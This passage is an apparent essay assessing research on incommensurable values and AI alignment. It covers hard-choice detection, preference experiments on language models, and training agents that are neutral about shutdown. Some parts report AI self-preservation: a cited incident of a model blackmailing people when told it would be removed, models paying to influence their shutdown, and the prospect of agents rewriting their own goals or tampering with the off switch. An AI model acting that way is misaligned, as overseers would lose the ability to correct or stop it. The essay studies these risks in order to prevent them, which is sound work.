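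This defence creates a serious problem for Wang. Many of the agents that companies now build are language models with access to software tools, and if one of them books the flight to Lisbon, the traveller goes to Lisbon whether or not the model "really" chose. If Wang sets these agents aside, his argument doesn't cover many of the systems that safety researchers worry about most. If he counts them as decision-makers, we need experiments to find out whether they recognise hard choices, because an argument about optimisation can't settle that question.

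He replies that developers use scalar rewards to balance goals like accuracy and harmlessness during training, so he thinks the weighing has already happened by the time anyone uses the model. But the objection to Goodman applies here too. A scalar reward ranks answers, and an answer that calls two options incommensurable can receive a high reward.

### Blockage, untrustworthiness and unreliability

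Wang derives three alignment problems from the failure to identify hard choices, and he considers blockage the most important. Most moral outlooks recognise several values and give no exact rate for trading one against another. An agent that optimises needs exact weights, but developers who want it to follow such an outlook have no correct ones to put in. Utilitarianism avoids this problem because it has only one value, and a theory like John Rawls's avoids it because it ranks its principles in strict order.

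The agent misrepresents the outlook, but it need not choose badly. If A is better than B at every acceptable rate, A also scores higher at whichever acceptable rate the agent uses, so an arbitrary choice of rate within the range will never make the agent pick the worse of two options. Keeping to one rate can even prevent a mistake. In Broome's argument, a student refuses the safe route to Britain and ends up on the risky one. An agent that kept to one rate couldn't do this, because if staying at home outscored the safe route, it would also outscore the risky one.

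Arbitrary weights do more harm when the same choice is made repeatedly. If a car's software shifts a little risk from passengers to cyclists, each decision may be acceptable on its own, but over millions of journeys cyclists always bear the added risk. Tossing a coin each time would have shared it between the two groups. Developers can also choose weights outside the acceptable range. This is much worse, but getting the weights wrong would be just as bad if the values had an exact exchange rate.

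The untrustworthiness problem is about how people would feel towards an agent that never finds anything hard. Wang suggests that if Sartre's student had formed a preference without difficulty, we would think something was wrong with him and hesitate to trust him with serious decisions. We may react the same way to the agent. However, people also judge machines by their record. And if people did trust a system more because it seemed to struggle, a developer could train it to sound torn without improving its decisions.

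Choices are an unreliable guide to preferences, and this affects AI systems trained on them. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it, may have found neither better and picked one anyway, or may have talked herself into a preference. The record of her choice is the same in each case, and the mathematics used to learn from choices can hide the difference. Goodman notes the common assumption that people choose an option with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its utility. If travellers choose Lisbon 60% of the time, this formula puts Lisbon's utility about 0.41 above Barcelona's, which is the natural logarithm of 60/40. The result is the same if most of them had no preference and took the first name on the list.

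This is the most practical of the three problems, because training on human comparisons is widespread. Developers could add an "incommensurable" button for the people who rate answers. But Wang doubts that ordinary raters could tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty without philosophical training, and he thinks a small group of trained experts would not represent the public.

Older software also failed to notice hard choices, and Wang admits that people have been happy to let it make decisions for them. He therefore doesn't object to AI systems merely for differing from us. He worries because they are more general than older programs and work with less direct supervision. A bank's loan program applies weights that someone chose for loans, whereas a general agent may apply its weights in situations nobody planned for. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the problem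 a matter of degree. Wang's concern also applies mainly to slower decisions, because he concedes that agents which act very fast are sometimes better off not noticing hard choices. For example, a car that handed each one back to its driver would be dangerous.

### Resolving a hard choice

An agent that could identify a hard choice would still have to deal with it. Wang reserves the word "resolve" for moving from no preference to a preference through deliberation, without learning any new facts, so choosing by coin toss doesn't count. He thinks people can resolve hard choices because they can rethink what they want, and the student would have remade himself by doing so. Existing AI agents can't do this in the same way. Some can adjust their own reward models, but only within a framework that human designers set up for their own purposes.

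Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) reach a similar conclusion from Chang's theory. They argue that robots cannot create reasons by committing to an option, and it is uncertain whether designers or users could commit on behalf of a robot that acts by itself.

An agent that has identified a hard choice can hand it to a person, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference. Wang sees some reason to want agents that revise their objectives if we ever hold AI agents accountable for what they choose, though he calls this a big "if". But he notes that such an agent's objectives might drift away from ours, that it would be harder to interpret, and that people may want to keep some value trade-offs for themselves. These objections are probably decisive for researchers who fear an AI takeover, because an agent that rewrites its own goals is close to what they are trying to prevent.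 They may therefore be glad that machines can't resolve hard choices.

### From hard choices to catastrophe

A longtermist deciding what to fund needs to know how any of this could lead to an existential catastrophe. The usual argument about takeover doesn't show how, because a system with long-term goals has reason to gather resources whether or not it can rank every pair of options. The best-known incidents of AI misbehaviour don't show it either. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, mentions that Anthropic's Claude resorted to blackmail when told it would be removed, and that xAI's Grok generated sexualised images of people without their consent. Neither case was a hard choice, because both actions are wrong on any acceptable weighing of values.

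When an interviewer asked Chang why it would matter much if AI systems went wrong only in hard cases, she gave the example of well-meaning parents who decide that their child will be a doctor, marry a certain person and live in a certain city. None of these choices need be bad, but the child ends up living her parents' version of her life. Chang argues that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts people's values, and that acting on the distortion at scale is misalignment. If she is right, many people could lose something important without any single decision looking like a mistake. Still, adult children can stop taking their parents' advice, and the loss would be existential only if people could no longer take back control of their decisions from AI systems.

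In war, a single bad decision might do great harm. Chang is involved in a project, led by Goodman at the US Department of Defense, to build algorithms that recognise the hard choices senior commanders face, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*. Without a warning that a choice is hard, a system might recommend an attack because it scored slightly higher than restraint, and the commander might never learn that the result depended on an arbitrary weight. The danger is serious, but requiring a person to authorise every escalation would guard against much of it, and would also cover easy choices that the system gets wrong.

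The link to AI safety that best fits longtermist concerns is the risk that someone fixes a system's values wrongly and nobody can later correct them. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any fixed statement of values, whether a reward function or a written constitution, becomes less adequate as a system grows more capable and independent. His reasons are that what people choose doesn't settle what they ought to choose, that their values are often incommensurable, and that a powerful system changes the world the statement was meant for. He imagines an assistant that must get its users' consent and becomes so good at building rapport that they agree to things they would once have refused. He thinks the trouble starts when a statement of values is no longer open to revision, though a fixed one is often good enough for limited tools under outside supervision.

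Incommensurable values make a powerful optimiser sensitive to arbitrary weights. Suppose a system can turn each unit of resources into one unit of either value in the worked example. At an exchange rate of 0.99 units of value 1 per unit of value 2, it will spend everything on value 1. At 1.01, it will spend everything on value 2. Both rates are within the acceptable range, so the whole outcome would depend on a difference that no moral argument could justify.

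But that outcome isn't necessarily a catastrophe. If every rate from 0.5 to 2 really is acceptable, even for such large amounts, then a future with only value 2 is no worse than a mixed one. Spizzirri says that an agent which breaks such ties arbitrarily can no longer be called aligned, but it still hasn't chosen anything worse than the alternatives. The outcome is a catastrophe only if the acceptable range changes at the extremes, as it surely would if the values were justice and efficiency and the system was about to eliminate justice altogether. The developers' mistake would then be to use a rate from ordinary choices where it no longer holds. They could make the same mistake with values that had an exact exchange rate at every point.

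Incommensurability matters more for what developers believe about the weights they give different values. Developers who think there is one correct weighting may treat disagreement as noise in the data and settle on a number permanently once the data look good enough. Those who think there is a range know that their number is partly a choice and that people could reasonably choose another later, which gives them a reason to keep a system's values open to revision. They already have another reason, however, since they may have got the values wrong, and a system that people can correct allows for both.

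## What incommensurability research would do, and what experiments show so far

McCay calls for models that recognise when they are weighing incommensurable values, ways of handling such decisions, and a way to assess how well models do. Wang sketches a design for recognising hard choices. Other researchers are training agents to lack certain preferences, so that the agents have no reason to resist shutdown. A funder could support five projects based on this work.

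| Project | Method | Expected output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hard choices | Score options with several acceptable sets of weights | An agent that reports when the scores conflict | Someone must decide which weights are acceptable |
| Handling them | Try out different responses on real decisions | Rules for when to ask a person and when to pick at random | Success is hard to measure if neither option is better |
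| A benchmark | Give models easy, equal, uncertain and hard choices | A score to compare models over time | Philosophers dispute the right answers |
| Better preference data | Let raters say that neither answer is better, then retest them | Training data with fewer arbitrary picks | Raters may just be unsure |
| Shutdown training | Reward agents for varying how long they run | Agents that won't pay to stay switched on | Results so far come from small models |

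### Detecting a hard choice

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models whose votes a system combines, usually to get a more accurate answer than any one model would give. Wang would instead use an ensemble to look for disagreement among the models. He borrows the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare the permissible rankings in a person's mind to the members of a jury. Developers would build several reward models into one agent and give each a slightly different but acceptable set of weights. The agent would then compare two options as follows.

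1. Each reward model scores both options and reports which is higher, or that they tie.
2. If every model favours the same option, the agent prefers that option.
3. If every model reports a tie, the agent is indifferent.
4. If some models favour one option and some the other, the agent has no preference and flags the choice as hard.

Suppose the agent must choose between options A and B from the worked example, using four reward models with exchange rates of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. A scores 10 on all of them, and B scores 6, 8, 10 and 12. Two models score A higher, one scores them equally and one scores B higher, so the agent flags the choice. If A improves to 11, three models score it higher but the fourth still scores B higher, so the agent still flags the choice, as the small improvement test requires. A majority vote would have picked A both times and hidden the disagreement. If A improves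 to 13, all four models score it higher, and the agent prefers it.

When A is exactly 12, three models rank A higher and the fourth produces a tie. Wang's description doesn't cover this case, so developers would have to decide whether one tie is enough to block a preference.

Two models would be enough in an example this simple. The gap between the two scores changes steadily as the exchange rate rises, so if the models at 0.5 and 2 agree, any model between them will too. But both extremes are needed, because without the model at 2 the agent would prefer A at 11 and fail to detect that the choice was hard. Real reward models are usually neural networks trained on examples, and their scores change less predictably, so an agent might need many of them. Wang accepts that an ensemble would probably be slow and expensive, and he doesn't test whether it would work.

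A more basic difficulty is that developers can't tell what caused a conflict between models from the conflict alone. Reward models often disagree because they were trained on too few examples of some kind of choice, in which case the flag means the developers need more data. Even with perfect data, someone who believes in a single correct rate but doesn't know it could build the same four models. Wang says his proposal differs from robust optimisation, an engineering method for choosing well when the weights are uncertain, because robust optimisation assumes a correct set of weights exists. This difference is in what the developers believe, and the agent could raise the same flags either way.

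This is partly good news for a funder, because the project doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree on whether the options are strictly incommensurable. An agent that reports "this result depends on a weight that reasonable people dispute" would be useful either way.

### What to do with a flagged choice

Chang wants the machine to stop and wait for a person. This lets people decide important trade-offs, but it takes their time and attention, and how much depends on the range of weights. With rates from 0.5 to 2, the agent flags every version of the choice in which A gives more than 6 and less than 12. With rates from 0.9 to 1.1, it flags only those between 7.6 and 8.4. A company could narrow the range so that its staff had far fewer questions to answer, but the agent would then go back to settling hard choices without asking them.

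A person adds authority to the decision because she can answer for it to the people it affects. That matters a great deal when a health service chooses a policy for allocating livers, which it does rarely and slowly, but less when a self-driving car has to choose between two nearly identical paths with no time to consult anyone.

Picking at random is faster and uses fewer resources, and Wang adds that it may be fairer. One drawback is that chance, rather than the agent's objectives, then explains the choice, which he thinks partly releases the agent from accountability. People can still hold the developers accountable for deciding to use a coin toss. False flags are a more practical problem. If one option is really better and the reward models disagree only because of poor data, the agent will choose the worse option half the time. A series of random picks can also lead to a bad outcome,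 as it could for Broome's student, unless the agent keeps track of what it has already turned down.

The agent could instead form a preference of its own. Suppose it deliberates and concludes that a unit of value 2 is worth at most 1.2 units of value 1. B is then worth at most 8.8, so the agent prefers A at 10. The new range lies inside the old one, so this choice does no harm. But the agent will carry the narrower range into later decisions. After enough decisions, it might have a single rate that no person chose. Its developers might not notice, because each step stayed within the limits they had set.

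Wang points out that an agent can resolve hard choices without being completely free to rewrite its objectives, but he suspects that it would be hard to draw the line between limited and unlimited revision. An agent that can edit its weights might also find a way to edit the limits on them. Some researchers argue that no AI system should be allowed to set its own objectives at all.

Wang would consider letting an agent revise its own goals only when neither asking a person nor picking at random is suitable. The clearest cases are decisions that are too urgent to wait for a person and too serious to leave to chance, such as those a weapon system makes under attack. An agent that revises its own goals would also be most dangerous there, so the argument for building one looks weak. A first project could leave out goal revision and study when to ask a person and when to pick at random.

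### What a valid test would need

McCay suggests that researchers might assess models with "a sort of Turing Test of incommensurability". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The natural adaptation would give both hard choices and ask whether the judge could tell their answers apart. In 2026 he called for a benchmark meant to show whether agents respond rationally to incommensurable values.

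Imitation is a poor measure of what a model detects about the options in a decision. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by people agonising over decisions, and a model could reproduce the agonising without detecting anything about the options. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from an AI research centre at Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* that argues more generally against asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person.

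A benchmark could drop the human comparison, but, as Wang points out, choices alone can't distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. A tester can narrow down the possible explanations by changing the options and asking again.

| What the tester does | If the options were equal | If the chooser lacked facts | If they were incommensurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves one option slightly | Prefers it | May still be unsure | Still has no preference |
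| Improves it a lot | Prefers it | Usually prefers it | Prefers it |
| Supplies the missing facts | Still indifferent | Usually forms a preference | Still has no preference |

The test must let the model answer "neither is better", "they are equal" or "I don't know". It also needs controls. A model should call identical options equal, and it shouldn't call a choice hard when one option is better in every respect. Swapping the order of the options shouldn't change the answer. Some of the cases must be new, because the training data will include many discussions of Sartre's student.

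A model that is unsure which moral view is correct could still give the same answers as one that treats the options as incommensurable, since no ordinary fact would settle the choice for either. The tester could ask the model to explain its answers, but then she would again be judging how well it writes. A benchmark of this kind can therefore measure whether a model treats hard choices consistently, but not whether it is right to call them hard, which philosophers disagree about.

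Researchers also need to check what a model says about its values against what it does. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, asked language models to rate values such as privacy and fairness and to trade them against each other. They then had eight of the models rank software requirements that embodied the same values, and the rankings often did not match the stated priorities. These were older models, but tests still need this check, because a model might describe a trade-off as agonising in conversation and then settle it without comment when booking flights or writing code.

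The same follow-up questions could improve the human data that developers train on. Wang doubts that ordinary raters could use an "incommensurable" button correctly, but they may not need one. A developer could let raters say that neither answer is better, then show them the pair again with one answer slightly improved. A rater who still says "neither" was probably not indifferent the first time, though she may only have been unsure. Each retest requires another comparison, but the developer would at least stop recording arbitrary picks as preferences.

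### Experiments on language models

Three recent experiments bear on whether language models have stable preferences. None was designed to measure incommensurability, and all three required the model to pick an option.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) investigated whether models make real trade-offs or only produce plausible answers. They told each model to score as many points as possible by picking 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brought a penalty: less computing power, restricted abilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, there was no penalty, but picking 2 earned the model free time. The researchers varied the strength of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and ran each strength 50 times. Testing eight models on six versions gave them 48 combinations to analyse.

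In 23 of the 48 combinations, the strength had a statistically significant effect on the model's choices. Only 5 combinations met the researchers' standard for meaningful coherence, while 17 showed weak trade-offs and 26 showed none. In one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up the points gradually as the restrictions on its abilities became more severe. In the other four, the model switched abruptly. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points at any risk of deletion above zero, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept taking them until the scale reached 5.

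We can learn little about incommensurability from these numbers. A model that took the three points whatever the penalty may just have been following instructions, since the prompt made points its goal. The scoring would also count against a model that handled hard choices sensibly, for example by taking the points when the penalty was trivial, refusing them when it was severe, and picking at random in between. Its random picks would vary from one penalty level to the next, so Mikaelson and colleagues would probably class the pattern as "unstable" and rate it a weak trade-off at best. They found unstable patterns in 22 combinations. Ordinary noise could explain all of them, but the choices alone can't rule out that the models were picking at random because the options were hard to compare.

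*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a method closer to the small improvement test. It tested an earlier finding by Mazeika and colleagues that language models have coherent preferences, and that these become more coherent as models get larger. The researchers took 100 statements about the state of the world and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making ladders of seven steps. They then asked the model to choose between each step and the same 30 other statements, repeating each comparison 20 times. If its preferences are coherent, the model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when both are compared with the same statement.

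On average, this held for 59.5% of the pairings of a ladder with a statement. The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting a model with reasoning switched on separately from the same model without it. Scores ranged from 10.1%, for a model trained only to predict text, to 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models did understand the ladders, since they chose the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97% of the time when comparing them directly. Reasoning raised the score of the full-sized GPT-5.4 from 41.3% to 58.6% and that of its smallest version from 25.3% to 58.2%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

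Ajayi and colleagues treat a reversal as a sign of incoherent values. But someone who found A and B incommensurable, and had to choose, might take A when it gave 10 and B when A gave 11, with neither option better than the other either time. Her choices would form the same pattern as the models' reversals, so a forced choice can't show whether preferences conflict or are missing. Philosophers disagree about whether her choices would be a mistake. Broome thinks they would be, and Chang thinks they need not be.

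Some evidence counts against the kinder reading. The models usually made the same choice in nearly all 20 trials, whereas random picking would have produced a more even split. However, the researchers ran them at temperature zero, a setting at which a model nearly always gives its likeliest answer, so even a very slight leaning would look like a firm choice. The models were also less consistent about religion and personal freedom than about life and species. The researchers suggest that the models were reproducing moral disagreements in their training text, but the comparison rests on one ladder for religion, three for personal freedom and four for life and species.

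*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, September 2026), the last of the three papers, comes closest to the idea of several permissible rankings. The researchers had seven open-weight models compare every pair in four sets of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. If a model has one ranking and makes random slips, then when it picks X over Y 60% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for a single noisy ranking to explain, even after the researchers controlled for question wording and option order.

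They then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five hidden rankings, drawn at random with fixed probabilities. Within a ranking, the chance of picking X over Y is

*α*/2 + (1 − *α*) / (1 + *e*^−(*x* − *y*)),

where *x* and *y* are the scores that the ranking gives the two items and *α* is the share of answers that are pure guesses. Allowing several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one did, especially for the car dilemmas and the half-lives. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking. Human answers needed the equivalent of about 2.6, including a large group that spared children and pregnant women and a smaller one that spared doctors and executives. DeepSeek-R1 14B came out at 4.9, although that figure is shaky, because in trials on artificial data the method was reliable only up to four rankings.

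The factual questions show why it would be a mistake to treat these rankings as the jury in Wang's ensemble. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 put it third in two of its hidden rankings and 41st in its main one. City populations have a correct order, so several rankings can come from confusion. Chawla and colleagues accept this for the factual tasks but attribute the multiple rankings in the moral tasks to a plurality of values. However, the statistical pattern is the same in both, and they have not yet checked the hidden rankings against anything else, such as the models' written reasoning. A model that answers from one ranking drawn at random also does not detect that the others disagree.

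An easy next experiment would be to reuse the seven-step ladders and add "equal" and "neither is better" as possible answers. Two states of the world can be equally good at one step of a ladder at most, because the next step up is an improvement and breaks the tie. Incommensurability could cover several neighbouring steps, with clear preferences above and below them. If a model's "neither" answers formed such a band, and the band survived rewording and extra information, that would be the first real sign that the model identifies hard choices. All the models in these experiments predate the strongest ones of late 2026, so the results may be out of date.

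### Missing preferences as a safety tool

AI systems might be designed to lack certain preferences themselves, as well as to detect missing preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that people can safely turn off, that neither block nor force the use of the off switch, and that pursue their objectives well while running. This is difficult because an agent can usually achieve more by staying on. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run.

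The proposal grew out of a theorem set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by reasoning backwards from the end, and that it cares about the results of tampering with the off switch but not about the tampering itself. Such an agent acts on its preferences between results, so it will tend to prevent shutdown if it expects to do more good by running for longer. Thornley tries to avoid this by dropping the requirement that the agent's preferences be complete.

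His agents have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. For example, a coin-collecting agent prefers four coins to three if both runs end at the same time, but has no preference between three coins in a short run and four or even five in a long one. This differs from indifference because a small improvement to one option doesn't create a preference. An agent that was indifferent between a short run and a long run with three coins each would prefer the long run if it offered a fourth, and would then have a reason to resist shutdown.

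Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each length of run is and tries to do well whichever length it gets. Suppose it could pay one coin to cut the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 5%. It wouldn't pay, because it would end up with one coin fewer whether the run was short or long. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* explains that the agent can still be useful, because its preferences between runs of the same length give it reason to collect coins efficiently.

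Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, have tried to train agents to behave this way. Their reward function rewards an agent for achieving its goal, but gives less each time the agent repeats a run of the same length. The best strategy is therefore to vary the length at random and achieve the goal as well as possible at each length. According to the paper's forum version, agents trained from scratch this way were 11% or 18% more useful than ordinary ones, depending on the learning method. The researchers also fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama language models, then put them in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut the average probability that Qwen would do so from 0.62 to 0.30, while Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23.

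That is encouraging for a method that had to generalise to a new setting, but a 30% chance of interfering with shutdown would be unacceptable in a powerful system. The theory also doesn't rule out all interference. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a post about whether agents with missing preferences can avoid bad sequences of choices, a reader worried that such an agent might settle on a plan that fixes the switch in one position and then stop its operators from changing it. Someone replied that they doubted the post's results cause trouble for Thornley's proposal in particular. His agents won't sacrifice anything to interfere with the switch, which rules out many such plans, but not interference that requires no sacrifice or happens as a side effect of something useful.

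For a funder whose main fear is an AI takeover, this is the most attractive of the five projects. It gives only limited support to the other four, because developers would be creating the missing preference on purpose and the plan could work even if human values were perfectly commensurable. It shares with them the technical work of training agents with missing preferences and checking that the preferences really are missing. That check is especially important here, because an agent that was merely indifferent about shutdown could pass a careless test and then resist shutdown once staying on offered it slightly more.

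## Whether incommensurability can be ignored in practice

If people can safely treat every choice as one between comparable things, they don't need an AI system that flags hard choices. The one reader who replied at length to McCay's first post gives two arguments for doing so, which are that taking incommensurability seriously would leave people unable to decide anything, and that even someone who thinks it probable should act as though all values had exchange rates. Each argument is only a few sentences long, but philosophers have worked on closely related problems in detail.

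### Would every choice become hard?

The paralysis objection has five steps.

1. Every action has some chance of trading one value for another.
2. A chance of getting something is worth some smaller amount of it for certain.
3. So every action trades an amount of one value for an amount of another.
4. If the values are incommensurable, nobody can rank such trades.
5. So anyone who believes in incommensurable values can never decide what to do.

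Step 1 is close to true, since even a drive to work carries a tiny risk of killing someone. Step 4 is the mistake, because people can rank many options whose values have no common unit. In the worked example, one unit of value 2 is worth between 0.5 and 2 units of value 1. Suppose someone can choose between one unit of value 1 for certain and a 1% chance of 4 units of value 2. By step 2, the chance is worth 0.04 units of value 2, which is between 0.02 and 0.08 units of value 1, so the certain unit is clearly better. Step 2 therefore helps people who believe in incommensurability, because it treats small chances as small amounts, and small amounts rarely affect which option is better.

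The choice does become hard if the chance is larger, between 12.5% and 50%, because neither option is then better. Below 12.5% the sure unit is better at every acceptable rate, and above 50% the gamble is.

The objection is much stronger if the range has no limits, so that any rate is acceptable. A one-in-a-million chance of 4 units of value 2 is then worth more than a sure unit of value 1 at any rate above 250,000 and less at any rate below it, so the choice is hard. The same is true of any chance, however small. One option would be better than another only if it did at least as well on both values, and few real options do.

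But two values like this are hard to find. Anyone who agrees that a big enough improvement would settle a choice has accepted a limit on the rate. Sartre's student would presumably have left for Britain if he could have ended the war by going. People who think that no economic gain could justify torture don't have an unlimited range either, because they always rank torture as worse.

A person can still choose between unranked options by taking any option that no alternative beats. If A gives 10 units of value 1, B gives 4 units of each value and D gives 3 units of each, she may take A or B but not D, which is worse than B. As long as there are finitely many options and her preferences don't run in a circle, at least one option will always be unbeaten. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion more formally: arguments like the small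 improvement test need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

### The credence argument

The reader's other argument is that nobody can be sure two values are incommensurable, so everyone should give some credence to their having an exchange rate. If the values are commensurable, there may well be a reason to act one way rather than the other, whereas there is none if they are incommensurable. People should therefore do whatever would be right if the values were commensurable. People sometimes argue about nihilism in the same way, saying that if nothing matters, nobody loses by acting as though something does.

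The argument's starting point is reasonable, since it would be rash to rule out the epistemicist view that there is an exact rate that nobody knows. The problem is its claim that incommensurability leaves people with no reason to act. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) describes someone who could become a lawyer or a poet. The pay is a reason to choose law and the fulfilment is a reason to choose poetry, but neither is decisive. If a third career paid less than poetry and was less fulfilling, she would be wrong to choose it over poetry, and she couldn't be wrong if she had no reasons.

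Someone who likes the credence argument could accept this and still say that the conflicting reasons don't favour A over B, so even a small chance of an exact rate should decide the choice. Suppose she gives 10% credence to the view that the only correct rate is 1, at which A is worth 10 units and B is worth 8. She gives the other 90% to the view that every rate from 0.5 to 2 is acceptable. If the second view contributed zero, A's expected advantage would be 0.2 units and she should choose A.

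But a difference of zero would mean that A and B were equal, and on the second view they are not. As Doody explains in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, a single utility function can't represent the preferences of someone who is torn in this way, so there is no single quantity whose expected value she could maximise. One alternative he discusses is a set of utility functions, one for each way of filling in the missing preferences. In the example, A's advantage on the second view runs from −2, at a rate of 2, to 4, at a rate of 0.5. Averaging each of these with the other view gives a range from −1.6 to 3.8. A is still ahead at some rates and behind at others, so the choice is as hard as before. The possibility of an exact rate would settle the choice only if she thought it more than 50% likely.

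The calculation assumes that she can measure the stakes on both views in the same units, which is a known difficulty for any average across moral views. But the credence argument depends on the same assumption, and also on the zero.

### Opaque sweetening

Philosophers disagree about whether a set of utility functions is the right tool. Much of the debate is about opaque sweetening, a puzzle from Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). In Doody's version, one of two closed boxes holds a voucher for a skiing holiday and the other holds a voucher for a beach holiday, with a fair coin having decided which is which. The person choosing has no preference between the holidays, and adding $20 to either wouldn't change that. Someone then adds $20 to the larger box.

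| Box | If the coin landed heads | If it landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | Skiing and $20 | Beach and $20 |
| Regular | Beach | Skiing |

Prospectists say she must take the larger box, because it gives her the same chances of the same holidays plus $20. It has higher expected utility on every utility function in her set. Deferentialists say she may take either. If the coin landed heads, she has no preference between skiing with $20 and the beach, and if it landed tails, she has no preference between the beach with $20 and skiing. So she already knows that she wouldn't prefer the larger box if she could see into both.

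Hare cautiously favours taking the larger box, and Francis and Gustafsson argue for it at length. They doubt that people should always adopt an attitude they know they would have with full information. Suppose one ticket wins a good prize if a fair coin lands heads and a slightly worse one if it lands tails, and another ticket does the reverse. Someone choosing between the tickets knows she will prefer one of them once she sees how the coin landed, but she should be indifferent beforehand.

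They also give a direct argument. In our example, someone has no preference between an apple and an orange but prefers either to poison. There are three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that the poison has swapped places with a fruit. Poison and fruit are easy to compare, and the states are equally likely, so she should be indifferent at each step, and therefore between gambles 1 and 4. Both give poison in state 3, so we can ignore that state. What remains in each gamble is a coin flip between an apple and an orange, with the fruits assigned to opposite sides of the coin in the two gambles. If she doesn't care which side gives which fruit, any improvement to one gamble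 should make her prefer it. By the same reasoning, she should base her choice between the boxes on the $20.

Prospectism also has awkward results. Doody imagines that the chooser can pay $2.50 for the larger box, which leaves her $17.50 of the $20 bonus, or roll a die. If it lands on 1, she gets the regular box; otherwise she gets the larger box free. Rolling gives her an average bonus of about $16.67, so prospectists say she must pay. Yet rolling would leave her $2.50 better off five times out of six, and otherwise give her a box she likes no less than the one she could have bought. Doody proves that no theory can allow missing preferences, let her roll the die and satisfy several other plausible principles, including transitivity. He thinks the most promising responses are to insist that she pay or to give up transitivity.

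Insisting that she pay seems the smaller sacrifice. A deferentialist who wants to resist the argument about the fruit and keep transitivity would probably have to say that it can matter which of two equally likely states brings the poison, even when everything at stake is easy to compare.

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) uses a related case to argue against incommensurability itself. Two people will each live as an artist or a banker, and neither life is better than the other. In the first lottery, a coin decides who becomes the artist and who becomes the banker. In the second, both become artists on heads and bankers on tails, and the artists' lives are slightly better than in the first lottery. The second lottery gives each person a better prospect, so it seems better overall. But each of its outcomes is incomparable with each outcome of the first, and it is strange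 for one lottery to be better than another when none of its outcomes is better than any of the other's.

Tarsney and colleagues think that a believer in incomparability would do best to accept the strange result. Francis and Gustafsson give an independent reason to accept it. In their example, a job offer pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, and the alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5. The alternative averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the first offer is better on both pay and holiday, although the applicant might not prefer it to either package by itself. A lottery can evidently be worse than an option that is better than none of its outcomes. Anyone who accepts the result has to give up deferentialism but can keep incommensurability.

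### Trips that change who will exist

*Incomparability implies nihilism* repeats the paralysis objection on a much larger scale. Driving to a shop delays other drivers, which changes when they conceive children and so which children are born. Over centuries, the trip replaces billions of people with others who are neither better nor worse. The driver's benefit is far too small to make one outcome better than the other. If it takes 50 points of benefit to justify each swap, a million swaps would need 50 million points. By this standard even saving a life is neither good nor bad, and the essay concludes that people should stop believing in incomparable goods.

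This case is like opaque sweetening, with whole populations in place of the contents of the boxes. The driver has no idea which people her trip will bring into existence, and any given population seems just as likely if she stays at home. One reader of the essay illustrates this with happiness and suffering, which he supposes have no precise exchange rate. The unforeseeable effects come to the same expected minutes of each whether or not she drives, so the only expected difference is the extra minute of happiness she gets from the trip, and a prospectist can call the trip good. This answer depends on the unknown effects balancing, and people who can't say whether they balance have a different problem.

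The essay anticipates this reply. If the driver learned that her trip would replace Steve the artist with Mary the neuroscientist, she would stop thinking the trip was good, and it is odd to endorse an action that you know you wouldn't endorse if you knew more. In the comments on the Forum version, Derek Shiller connects this to the "principle of reflection", roughly, that people should already believe what they know they would believe if they were better informed. He calls the principle controversial but very intuitive. The principle resembles the deferentialists' reasoning, and the example of the two tickets is a reason not to apply such reasoning to every attitude.

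If the essay is right about the populations, the driver has to accept that her trip will almost certainly not make the world better, even though it is worth taking. This uncomfortable consequence is a reason to doubt that human lives are incomparable, but she can still decide whether to drive.

### Money pumps

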